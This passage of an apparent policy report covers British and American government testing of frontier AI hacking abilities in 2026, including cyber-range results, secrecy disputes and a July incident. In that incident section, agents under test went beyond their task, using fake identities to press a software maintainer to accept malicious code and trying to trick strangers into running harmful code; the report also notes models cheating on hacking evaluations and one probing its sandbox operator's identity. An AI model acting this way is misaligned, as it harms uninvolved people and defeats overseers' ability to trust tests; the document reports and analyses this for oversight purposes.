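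Measuring the gap between models in months can also make them seem closer than they are. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only four months older, but between the two releases Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was far better at hacking. In the US centre's tests on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored about 21% and Mythos Preview 57%. The British institute warned that its result couldn't be used to predict whether open models would soon make a similar jump.

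Later that month the two governments jointly tested another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, and published the results a week after its release in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so the Wilson interval for its true success rate runs from about 2% to 40%. The range also had no defenders. The testers called their assessment preliminary because they had run only a few tests, and they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They scored GLM-5.2 at 24% on that benchmark, up from 21% two weeks earlier, without explaining the change.

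The British finding was easy to put to practical use. A bank's security team, for example, could treat it as a rough estimate of how long it had before criminals might get current AI abilities without the current safeguards. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported the main number to general readers in August. Its headline did not say that the finding applied only to hacking, although the institute had said that the tests supported no conclusions about other abilities. The article also used the institute's old name, the AI Safety Institute, 18 months after it had changed.

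### Findings for a wider audience

Two British publications in December 2025 were less tied to a particular product or threat. One was a study of what makes AI persuasive, with more than 76,000 participants. Beaumont described it as the institute's first paper in the journal Science. The study fitted the new mandate because Kyle had promised to protect "democratic values" from people who would misuse AI.

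A large sample is especially useful in persuasion research, where effects can be small. Publication in Science also meant that outside experts had reviewed the paper, so readers didn't have to rely on the government's own assessment of it. It gave the institute a way to reach researchers who weren't interested in jailbreak reports. But nobody has an obvious duty to act on a general finding about persuasion, whereas OpenAI had to deal with a flaw in ChatGPT Agent.

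The other was AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's first public analysis of results from two years of testing. Beaumont said its main findings were that models' abilities in hacking, biology, chemistry and software engineering had grown rapidly and that safeguards had improved. He wanted it to give ministers and the public data instead of speculation, and he listed it first among the year's ten achievements.

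The UK government cited the report largely to promote the institute. Its *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called the institute "the world's flagship state-backed AI evaluation body". The government also noted that no model had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour" in the tests, which is less reassuring if models can recognise a test. It stressed that the report neither predicted the future nor assessed current real-world risks. Stating those limits was honest, but they left a minister or hospital manager with little idea of what to do differently after reading the report.

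Beaumont reported that an exercise with the security company Grey Swan had found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. That is far more than the dozen or so reports to OpenAI, but the figure was hard for outsiders to assess because he didn't mention which products had the flaws, how serious they were or whether anyone had fixed them. The unnamed models of May 2024 had posed a similar problem.

The institute had estimated that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind in hacking, but it first published that estimate in July 2026, alongside the newer estimate of a shorter lag. A company deciding in 2025 how quickly to strengthen its network could not use it.

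## April to November 2026: the test of Claude Mythos and the end of public US reports

In April 2026 the UK institute published its test results on Claude Mythos Preview while people could still act on them. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gave it only to a limited group of organisations to look for security flaws. The institute, the only government body outside the United States with access, released its results six days after the announcement, and The New York Times reported that security experts cited them widely. Two months later, White House officials reportedly told the US centre to stop publishing reports on the models it tested, partly out of concern about models like Mythos.

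### Three complete attacks in ten attempts

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The main range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. The institute later used the same range to test the Chinese models.

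Mythos was the first model to complete the whole 32-step attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. These figures imply that Mythos's other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, so most of its lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three complete attacks.

The range results were fairly good evidence that Mythos was better than the other models, but gave only a rough idea of how often it would succeed. Mythos succeeded in three of its ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. Opus 4.6 failed in all ten of its attempts. If the two models were equally good and had three successes between them, the chance that all three would belong to Mythos is (10 × 9 × 8) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18), or about one in ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also failed in all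 ten of its attempts, and including it lowers the chance to about 3%.

The institute stated the test's limits. It had told Mythos to attack and given it network access, and the range had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, but that nobody could be sure how it would do against well-defended ones. Mythos failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

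Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and the institute expected it to do better with a higher limit. The test could therefore have understated what a patient attacker with a large budget could do. It could also have overstated the danger to a bank with good security staff.

### Why outside experts used the result

It helped that the institute's report on Mythos, unlike its 2025 estimate of the open-weight gap, came out while companies were still deciding how worried to be. The institute could work quickly because it had already built the range and described it in a paper, which also made it hard to accuse the testers of designing the task to suit Mythos.

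Expressing the result in human working hours made it easy to understand. A hospital manager may not know whether 73% on a set of hacking challenges is alarming, but can see why it matters that software sometimes does 20 hours of an expert's work alone. The institute also advised organisations to respond by installing security updates, controlling access, configuring systems securely and keeping thorough logs.

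The law firm Stephenson Harwood emphasised two other advantages. Governments wanted someone other than Anthropic to verify the claims about Mythos, and the institute had run the same tests of hacking skill since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models on equal terms. The second point is only partly right, because the institute added harder tasks as models improved. Its comparison on the easier challenges goes back to GPT-3.5, but on the harder ones it covers only models since August 2025.

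The result also suited Anthropic, which had publicly said that Mythos was unusually good at hacking. Publishing it is weak evidence of the institute's independence, because contradicting the company would have taken more courage. It is better evidence of the institute's skill, because the institute added details that Anthropic had little reason to advertise, such as the seven incomplete attacks and the absence of defenders.

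Some sceptics used the result. In *Mythos or mirage*, written for the security consultancy Airbus Protect, Jowers (2026) warned against "unbridled enthusiasm" for AI in security and told readers to look past the marketing, but still relied on the British evaluation for a first view of what the model could do. Acceptance of the measurement by a sceptic of the product is better evidence of the tester's credibility than praise from Anthropic would be.

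### How the result aged

Some readers found the test more reassuring than its results justified. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that Mythos could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks. The institute had not tested Mythos on any hardened networks, and had said it didn't know whether Mythos could do this.

In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three in April, and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The improvement on The Last Ones could be partly chance, since the intervals overlap, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

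The institute had also underestimated the pace of change. In November 2025 it estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Ability would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the faster trend, though it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a one-time jump.

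By July, four publicly available models had completed The Last Ones, according to the joint British and American report on Kimi K3 published by NIST. The most capable succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. The range, which no model could finish in March, was becoming too easy to be useful for comparing the best models. The institute had foreseen this in April and planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

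### The US centre loses two directors

The US centre had at least as much material to publish. By 5 May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but it had published reports on only a handful. It had also just changed directors.

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre, but he lasted four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department picked someone else, Chris Fall, while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. The Washington Post, as relayed by MeriTalk, reported that the department asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The two accounts are compatible, since the department may have changed its choice because the White House told it to.

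The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year it had designated the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A director who used to work for a company the centre tests may have a conflict of interest. Britain had addressed that problem by making Hogarth sell his shares, and had kept hiring from the companies. If a past job at Anthropic disqualifies a candidate, the centre loses many of the people who understand frontier models best.

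Fall was a more conventional choice. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, worked at the Office of Naval Research, and spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (2026, *Scoop*) that the appointment had always been temporary, although NIST had called him simply the director in May. Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

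The senior technical staff were more stable than the leadership. Paul Christiano, whose appointment in 2024 had reportedly angered NIST scientists, was still head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The article described the centre as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington and little influence over decisions.

### Executive Order 14409

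President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It gave the most important decisions about testing models' hacking ability to the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spying agency. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a process with four main parts:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified set of benchmarks for hacking ability.
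2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

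The order does not mention the US centre. It requires the three agencies to consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, compared the order with a draft from May and found that the draft did not include the Commerce Department in the consultation. The draft also allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14.

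Thirty days would be an improvement on the week or less that Britain had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and is close to the 20 business days in the European code of practice. But the order rules out any compulsory licence or clearance before release, so a developer can decline. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that major developers might refuse, that the government might define covered models too narrowly, and that 30 days might not be enough. The order also provided no new funding.

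The NSA was a reasonable choice for part of this work. It has excellent hackers and knows about attacks that it can't discuss with civilian scientists. It had already helped the centre test o1 in 2024, and the order changed its role from helping with tests to judging models. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo summarised, some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

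The agencies finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline, according to a White House official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). They then kept it private and briefed only the companies they had invited. Semafor reported industry fears that other companies wouldn't volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime". The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the documents and sued for them. The government released 132 pages in September, but they revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

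### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the US centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. The newspaper's unnamed sources identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials responsible. The reported reason was growing concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre would keep testing models and sharing its results inside government.

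The White House did not confirm the instruction, and told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI plans. But later events support the Journal's report. Members of Congress from both parties wrote to the administration about it, and in November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News described a centre that "has stopped publishing its research".

That description is too broad, because the centre continued to publish some methods and some findings about Chinese models. In July it published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and, with the UK institute, its tests of Kimi K3. On 24 November it asked for public comments on draft guidance for uplift studies, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The public mainly lost the prospect of reports on new American models. The centre had published few of those, and its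 detailed public tests of Claude and o1 dated from 2024.

Chinese models may have been treated differently for a technical reason. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so a report on one reveals less than a report based on confidential access to an unreleased American system. But the testing body had an official duty to promote American technology and now published mainly on that technology's foreign rivals, so outsiders could hardly be expected to assume that this was the reason.

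Because of the pause, the public also couldn't compare the centre's findings with what the government did next. Within days of the Journal's report, a White House directive led Anthropic to shut off two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Journal's reporter told PBS that this was the first known case of the government effectively telling a leading AI company that its models weren't safe for the public. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested the technology days earlier, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its capabilities. Transformer also reported that the decision came out of a struggle between senior advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. If the tests supported the shutdown, publishing even a summary would have strengthened the government's case.

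### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Some findings should stay secret. If the NSA tested a model on a flaw in a common office router that the manufacturer hadn't fixed yet, a report that the model broke in would tell criminals where to look. The choice of test questions can also be revealing. Hickok (2026) strongly opposed the new arrangements in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepted that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

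Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes traced the error in Singapore's maths score only because they shared code and logs. A team working alone on a classified test might never notice a similar error. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) made the related criticism that the NSA's director helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors.

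Without public reports, network defenders also lose a shared baseline. Published results let anyone follow progress on The Last Ones, from Mythos's three successes in April to Kimi K3's single success in July, and security teams can plan accordingly. Hickok noted that many security staff at companies running critical infrastructure would not know the results of the NSA's tests, and that even some of a model's own developers might not, if they lacked clearance. She also doubted that foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI for their use, which seems a reasonable doubt because the agency spies on foreign governments.

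The British report on Mythos shows how much a tester can publish without helping attackers. It gave the number of attempts, the steps completed, the computing limit, the estimated time a human would need and the weaknesses of the test, but left out attack code and records of the model's commands. The institute still keeps much of its research private and shares it with selected agencies and companies. An American report could do the same, as the joint report on Kimi K3 did six weeks after the reported instruction.

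Such a report would give defenders a baseline, but it wouldn't let outsiders verify the score. For that, the Federation proposed bringing in government-funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University. These centres have staff who can work with classified material, and they don't take money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would keep the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

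This is a sensible compromise, and better than having nobody check the NSA's work. Its weakness is that the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. The centres would be independent of the AI companies but less clearly independent of the agency whose work they were checking.

Partial publication also works only if the tester decides in advance what it will release. A body that chooses after seeing the results can publish whatever suits its ministers and classify the rest, and each decision may look reasonable on its own. People learned about the pause from a newspaper. The administration could instead have announced that it would withhold the tasks but publish overall scores for every model after its release, whatever the developer's nationality.

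### Questions from Congress and a bill

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June. In the letter, posted on his U.S. Senate website, he praised the NSA's expertise and supported its security work, but asked the administration to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that the centre's findings helped other researchers and had made American businesses aware of DeepSeek's weaknesses. Budd's support for the NSA makes the letter more persuasive, because he evidently thought secret work and publication were compatible.

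Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, sent Lutnick a letter with sharper questions on 13 August. He asked why the director had changed more than once, why documents about testing agreements had been removed from the department's website, and why the reports had been blocked. He wrote in one part of the letter that Fall had resigned and in another that Fall had been ousted, which shows how unclear the facts were even to Congress.

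Khanna also complained that the centre no longer published findings on Chinese propaganda in its evaluations of Chinese models, although Trump's AI plan had called for such work. Such findings had been among the most disputed in the 2025 report on DeepSeek. Critics fairly objected that the centre had run no similar test for American bias, and leaving the findings out removed that objection.

The House Science Committee voted unanimously on 25 June for a bill that would give the centre a legal basis. Roll Call reported that it would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the centre's normal allocation. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, considered that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. According to Transformer,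 a House rule prevented the committee from exceeding the $20 million ceiling.

The extra money would matter to such a small body. Transformer put the centre's funds for 2026 at about $15 million, the usual $10 million plus half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The loan explains the higher figure that the Institute for Progress had given. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some legislators had discussed moving it to the Energy, Defense or State departments, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting business can conflict with finding faults in companies' products.

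A law would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit, but it wouldn't necessarily make the centre independent. If a statute had only confirmed the centre's existence and budget, Cairncross could still have given the same instruction in June. To prevent that, Congress would have to require the centre to publish, with defined exceptions, or limit who can overrule its decisions about publication.

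### A new name and a line to the White House

In the autumn the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the new name did not limit the centre to testing machines far cleverer than people. The phrase "SI-Driven Uplift" in the title of its November guidance could easily confuse foreign readers who don't know this.

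Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Three other officials were to lead it with him. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force had no statutory authority. The centre had already been left off the list of agencies in "Gold Eagle", the White House's new clearinghouse for security flaws, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*.

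On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The AP cited two anonymous former officials and didn't identify the office. Critics feared that political staff might alter or play down findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

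Hogarth reported directly to the British prime minister in 2023, which helped him hire staff and get computers quickly. But his appointment was public, and he was building a team that intended to publish its findings. An informal arrangement is harder to defend because outsiders don't know who can change a report, or whether anyone has. Fewer people may believe the centre's findings, even if its staff produce the same ones as before.

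### Voluntary promises and outside auditors

In September leading AI companies joined a voluntary safety pact with the White House. Trump called the pact "tremendous self-policing". By early November his administration hadn't explained how it would monitor the companies.

Outside auditors could do some of that monitoring, including checks that a short test of a model can't cover, such as whether a company follows its own safety rules. But the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argued that safety claims about AI rest on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies choose. A company doesn't solve that problem by hiring an auditor, because it is still the auditor's customer.

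Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had drafted a broader bill that would address part of it. According to Transformer, the draft would move the centre out of NIST and have it license and oversee AI model auditors. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Nobody had introduced the bill by July, and $10 million a year would hardly be enough for the centre to oversee a new profession.

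## August to December 2026: a security failure and a suspension of access in Britain

In early August 2026, the UK institute admitted that AI agents it was testing had acted against people uninvolved in the test. Seven weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. The institute was largely at fault for the agents' actions, but the reported White House request seems to have had little to do with its conduct, and the institute can do less to prevent another one.

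### Ten runs out of 122

The incident happened while the institute was comparing a new cyber range with an older one. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), testers ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. They gave the agents open internet access to let them download tools, as a human attacker would. They also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the most the models could do. Both choices were common among evaluators.

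In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also tried to trick strangers and their AI coding tools into running harmful code. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused accounts it had set up.

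The institute found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that the margin of safety was sometimes narrow and depended on people being careful. No agent broke out of the sandbox, the sealed environment that protected the institute's other systems. The agents could reach the internet without doing so because the testers had left access open.

Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine runs were Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 made 43 runs in total, which gives a rate of about 21%, with a Wilson interval from 11% to 35%. The interval assumes that the runs were independent, but they weren't, because some agents built on what others had left behind. The institute said it couldn't yet estimate how likely the behaviour was in other settings, and it couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its targets were real.

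### What the institute got wrong

The institute stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert on 28 July, but the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July. Nobody had built real-time monitoring for the evaluation. The institute's general security system raised the alert only when an agent sent data through a network that people often use to disguise their traffic. An agent that had used an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

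The testers had also made mistakes in the task. In a number of runs, the instructions led the agent to conclude wrongly that it couldn't solve the challenge without breaking the rules. The institute thought that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more serious rule-breaking, though it noted that some agents overstepped even with correct instructions. It had made a milder mistake of this kind in 2024, when a faulty tool held back Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This time the fault may have contributed to an attack on a third party, as well as making the results harder to trust.

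The AI Security Institute's own research should have made it more careful. In April 2026 it reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the organisation's name and the identity of a human operator, despite countermeasures. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it published its finding that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. It already had fine-grained network controls in every other kind of evaluation, so the tests that used the models best at hacking, with the fewest filters, also had the loosest controls on internet access. The institute said it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough.

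OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed incidents of their own, and the security company Irregular had one on 29 July while testing an OpenAI model, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. The institute's incident is therefore poor evidence that it was less competent than other evaluators. But the institute had published a sandboxing toolkit for others to use, so people could reasonably have expected it to be more careful than average.

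### How much credit the disclosure deserves

The institute published its account and a 35-page technical report within eight days of the alert. It told GitHub, the site where the worst activity took place, and worked with the company to notify users and clean up. Public Digital's *What the AISI incident teaches us about modern cyber resilience* (2026) called the depth and clarity of the technical report "phenomenal". The software developer Simon Willison (2026), whose comment began "It happened again", was less impressed.

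A cover-up would have been risky and probably short-lived, because the maintainer had seen the malicious code, GitHub had to know about it, and two leading companies had already made similar admissions. The institute's admissions about the faulty instructions and the outdated risk judgement are better evidence of honesty, because outsiders would have struggled to discover either.

The institute put a favourable gloss on the story. It wrote that this was "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" and that it had surfaced in a controlled evaluation, although the evaluation wasn't controlled in the way that mattered most to the maintainer.

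Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reported that some commentators wondered whether the run of incidents was a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. That is unlikely in the British case, since the institute sells no models and its report was embarrassing.

The institute said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review, but they hadn't settled the scope when it published. METR knows the subject well and is independent of the British government, but it has ties to the institute. It was one of the taskforce's first partners in 2023 and built its testing platform on the institute's software. The institute chose its own reviewer, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic face possible formal investigations by the European Commission over their own incidents.

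### The pause and the partial restart

After the incident the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised three changes:

- Internet access: testers would have to justify it instead of granting it by default, and the cyber ranges would get finer controls on where agents could connect.
- Monitoring: new systems would watch each evaluation as it ran and could flag or block actions outside the task.
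- Design: testers would assume that a capable model may overstep and would limit in advance what it could do. They would also check that the intended solution worked.

On 1 October the AI Security Institute announced that it had made all three changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as a first phase of work, which allowed the institute to resume most of its evaluations.

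Tighter controls may make the tests less informative. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argued that controlled internet access is sometimes essential, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it loses realism. If an agent fails on a closed range, testers may not know whether it lacked the skill or only the tools it would normally download. The institute said it wanted to preserve realism, but a safer range will probably be somewhat less realistic.

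### Whether anyone changed their behaviour

CyberScoop reported that OpenAI would review its procedures for outside testing, including how it handles testers' requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test. These are sensible precautions, but they give a developer more say over how outsiders examine its models, so a tester that made a safety mistake has lost a little independence.

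Anthropic did its own analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did, according to the AI Security Institute's 23 October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The company evidently accepted that the behaviour was real and worth explaining, and didn't simply blame the testers' settings.

On 28 September the institute used what it had learned in a new evaluation of unsanctioned attacks of this type, this time in simulations. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried them out more often than the company's earlier models. The institute published this criticism in a week when its access to OpenAI's next models was in doubt, which is some of the best evidence that it doesn't soften its findings to please developers.

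Ministers gave the AI Security Institute more to do. On 22 September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely. The institute would play a key part, according to its paper *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). Ministers may still have had confidence in the institute, or they may have had no other body to turn to.

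Critics' doubts were more about the institute's powers than its testers. In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

### The White House request

By then the institute had also lost early access to at least one important model. In September Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 and made it available only to a group of American organisations. On 22 September it launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them.

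A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted the official's other reason: "Because they're American companies". The request was consistent with June's executive order, which put American agencies ahead of other trusted partners.

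The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, described the change as a sign of a softer American attitude to international work on AI safety. Most of what is known about the dispute comes from unnamed officials, as the table shows.

| Party | On the request | On the reversal |
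|---|---|---|
| White House | An unnamed senior official explained it to Politico, but the press office did not reply to questions | No immediate reply to Reuters |
| Anthropic | Declined to comment, though its own announcement limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations | No immediate reply to Reuters |
| OpenAI | Declined to comment | No immediate reply to Reuters |
| British side | An unnamed official confirmed Politico's report, and the institute's director acknowledged that it lacked access to Mythos 5.1 | The institute later reported on a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 |

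Mythos 5.1 is the only model the institute is known to have missed. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, presented the three models launched on 22 September as affected too, but neither company had answered a request for confirmation when the article appeared. The institute could still test those models once they were on sale, but that would have been too late to fix anything before the launch.

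The commonly quoted length of the interruption, 17 days, is also approximate, because it is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the Politico report, so the interruption was probably longer. The Telegraph also reported only that companies were free to share models again, not that any had delivered one.

The institute's December report on monitoring is the best evidence that early tests resumed. It included results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic had shared the successor to the model it withheld in September. The report doesn't show whether OpenAI has done the same, or whether American agencies had the Anthropic model first.

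### Why a good reputation did not help

Anthropic had trusted the institute with Mythos Preview in April, but by September it was withholding a newer version. The testers were no less skilled than they had been five months earlier, and nobody in Washington is known to have complained about their work.

The July incident is another possible explanation, since it involved an Anthropic model and access reportedly returned ten days after the institute announced its new security measures. But the American official gave different reasons for the request, and the policy seems to be older than the incident. On 18 July, ten days before the alert, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The article also noted that the administration had earlier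 stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

Technical credibility was enough to secure access in 2023 and 2024 because it persuaded the developers, who decided who saw their models. In September 2026 the White House was in effect making that decision, and it did not need a foreign tester's findings because it had its own agencies. The institute's reputation may have helped British diplomats argue for the reversal, but there is no public account of how they achieved it. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, described the result as a big win for Britain and expected a fight over the international regulation that ministers were preparing to call for.

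### A legal power to demand models

The Labour government that took office in 2024 promised an AI bill. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told executives that it would focus on large language models such as those behind ChatGPT, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. The bill would also have made the institute an arm's-length body, with some independence from ministers. The institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, which if anything brings it closer to ministers.

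Ministers then became less keen. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a minister, replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI, and should do so where people use it. That October, Baroness Lloyd gave much the same answer to a peer who asked about binding regulatory functions for the institute. The institute still had no such powers in November 2026. October's clause on inspecting AI companies suggested that this might change, but in December the business secretary refused to require independent tests.

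The ministers' answer has two weaknesses. Many existing regulators lack the money, powers and technical knowledge to do the job, as the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* pointed out. And the July incident happened in a test, with versions of the models that no customer could buy. The institute itself wrote in October that risks were now emerging during development, but that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

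A legal power to require testing would still have done little about Mythos 5.1. Parliament can make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic wasn't offering that model to British customers. If the White House asks a company to wait and British law requires it to hand the model over, the company can avoid the conflict by delaying or cancelling its British launch. Ministers fear losing foreign technology this way. The power would be more useful against a company that merely found testing inconvenient, as some seem to have done in 2024, and it would give the institute less reason to stay quiet about a refusal.

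### Work that needs less permission

The institute could instead spend more time on models that are already public. Nobody in Washington can withhold a model that anyone can download or buy, and the institute's work on Chinese open-weight models has been useful to defenders. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that doing less pre-release testing would free staff for other work.

A tester who waits for a model's launch can't prevent the first harm. If an open-weight model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can't recall the copies people have downloaded. With a closed model, the tester normally sees only the version with its safeguards on. Some of the most worrying models never went on general sale. One was Mythos Preview, the model that mattered most in April, and a body that tested only public models would have missed it.

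Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want the institute to support private assurance firms, which test AI systems for paying clients. The institute would develop Inspect into an industry standard and help government buyers decide what tests to require for critical infrastructure. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which checks the competence of testing companies in other fields, could then certify firms that met the requirements. The government estimates that assurance could be worth nearly £20 billion a year to Britain by 2030, up from a little over £1 billion now.

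This plan creates a conflict of interest because clients pay the firms that judge them. Accreditation can confirm that a firm follows a method, but it can't make the method reliable, and the institute has said the science is too young to certify any system as safe. Irregular's incident also suggests that private evaluators have the same problems with containment. Private firms also have no stronger claim to access unreleased American models than the British government does. They could do good work on AI systems in hospitals or power stations, but they would not replace the early tests.

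Cavanaugh and Camilleri also propose that the institute lead research on neglected subjects with the science funder ARIA. These include verification (ways to check claims about AI systems) and how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. Research on identifying agents would have helped the maintainer who was arguing in July with several people invented by one agent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain could be an honest broker because it isn't one of the two AI superpowers.

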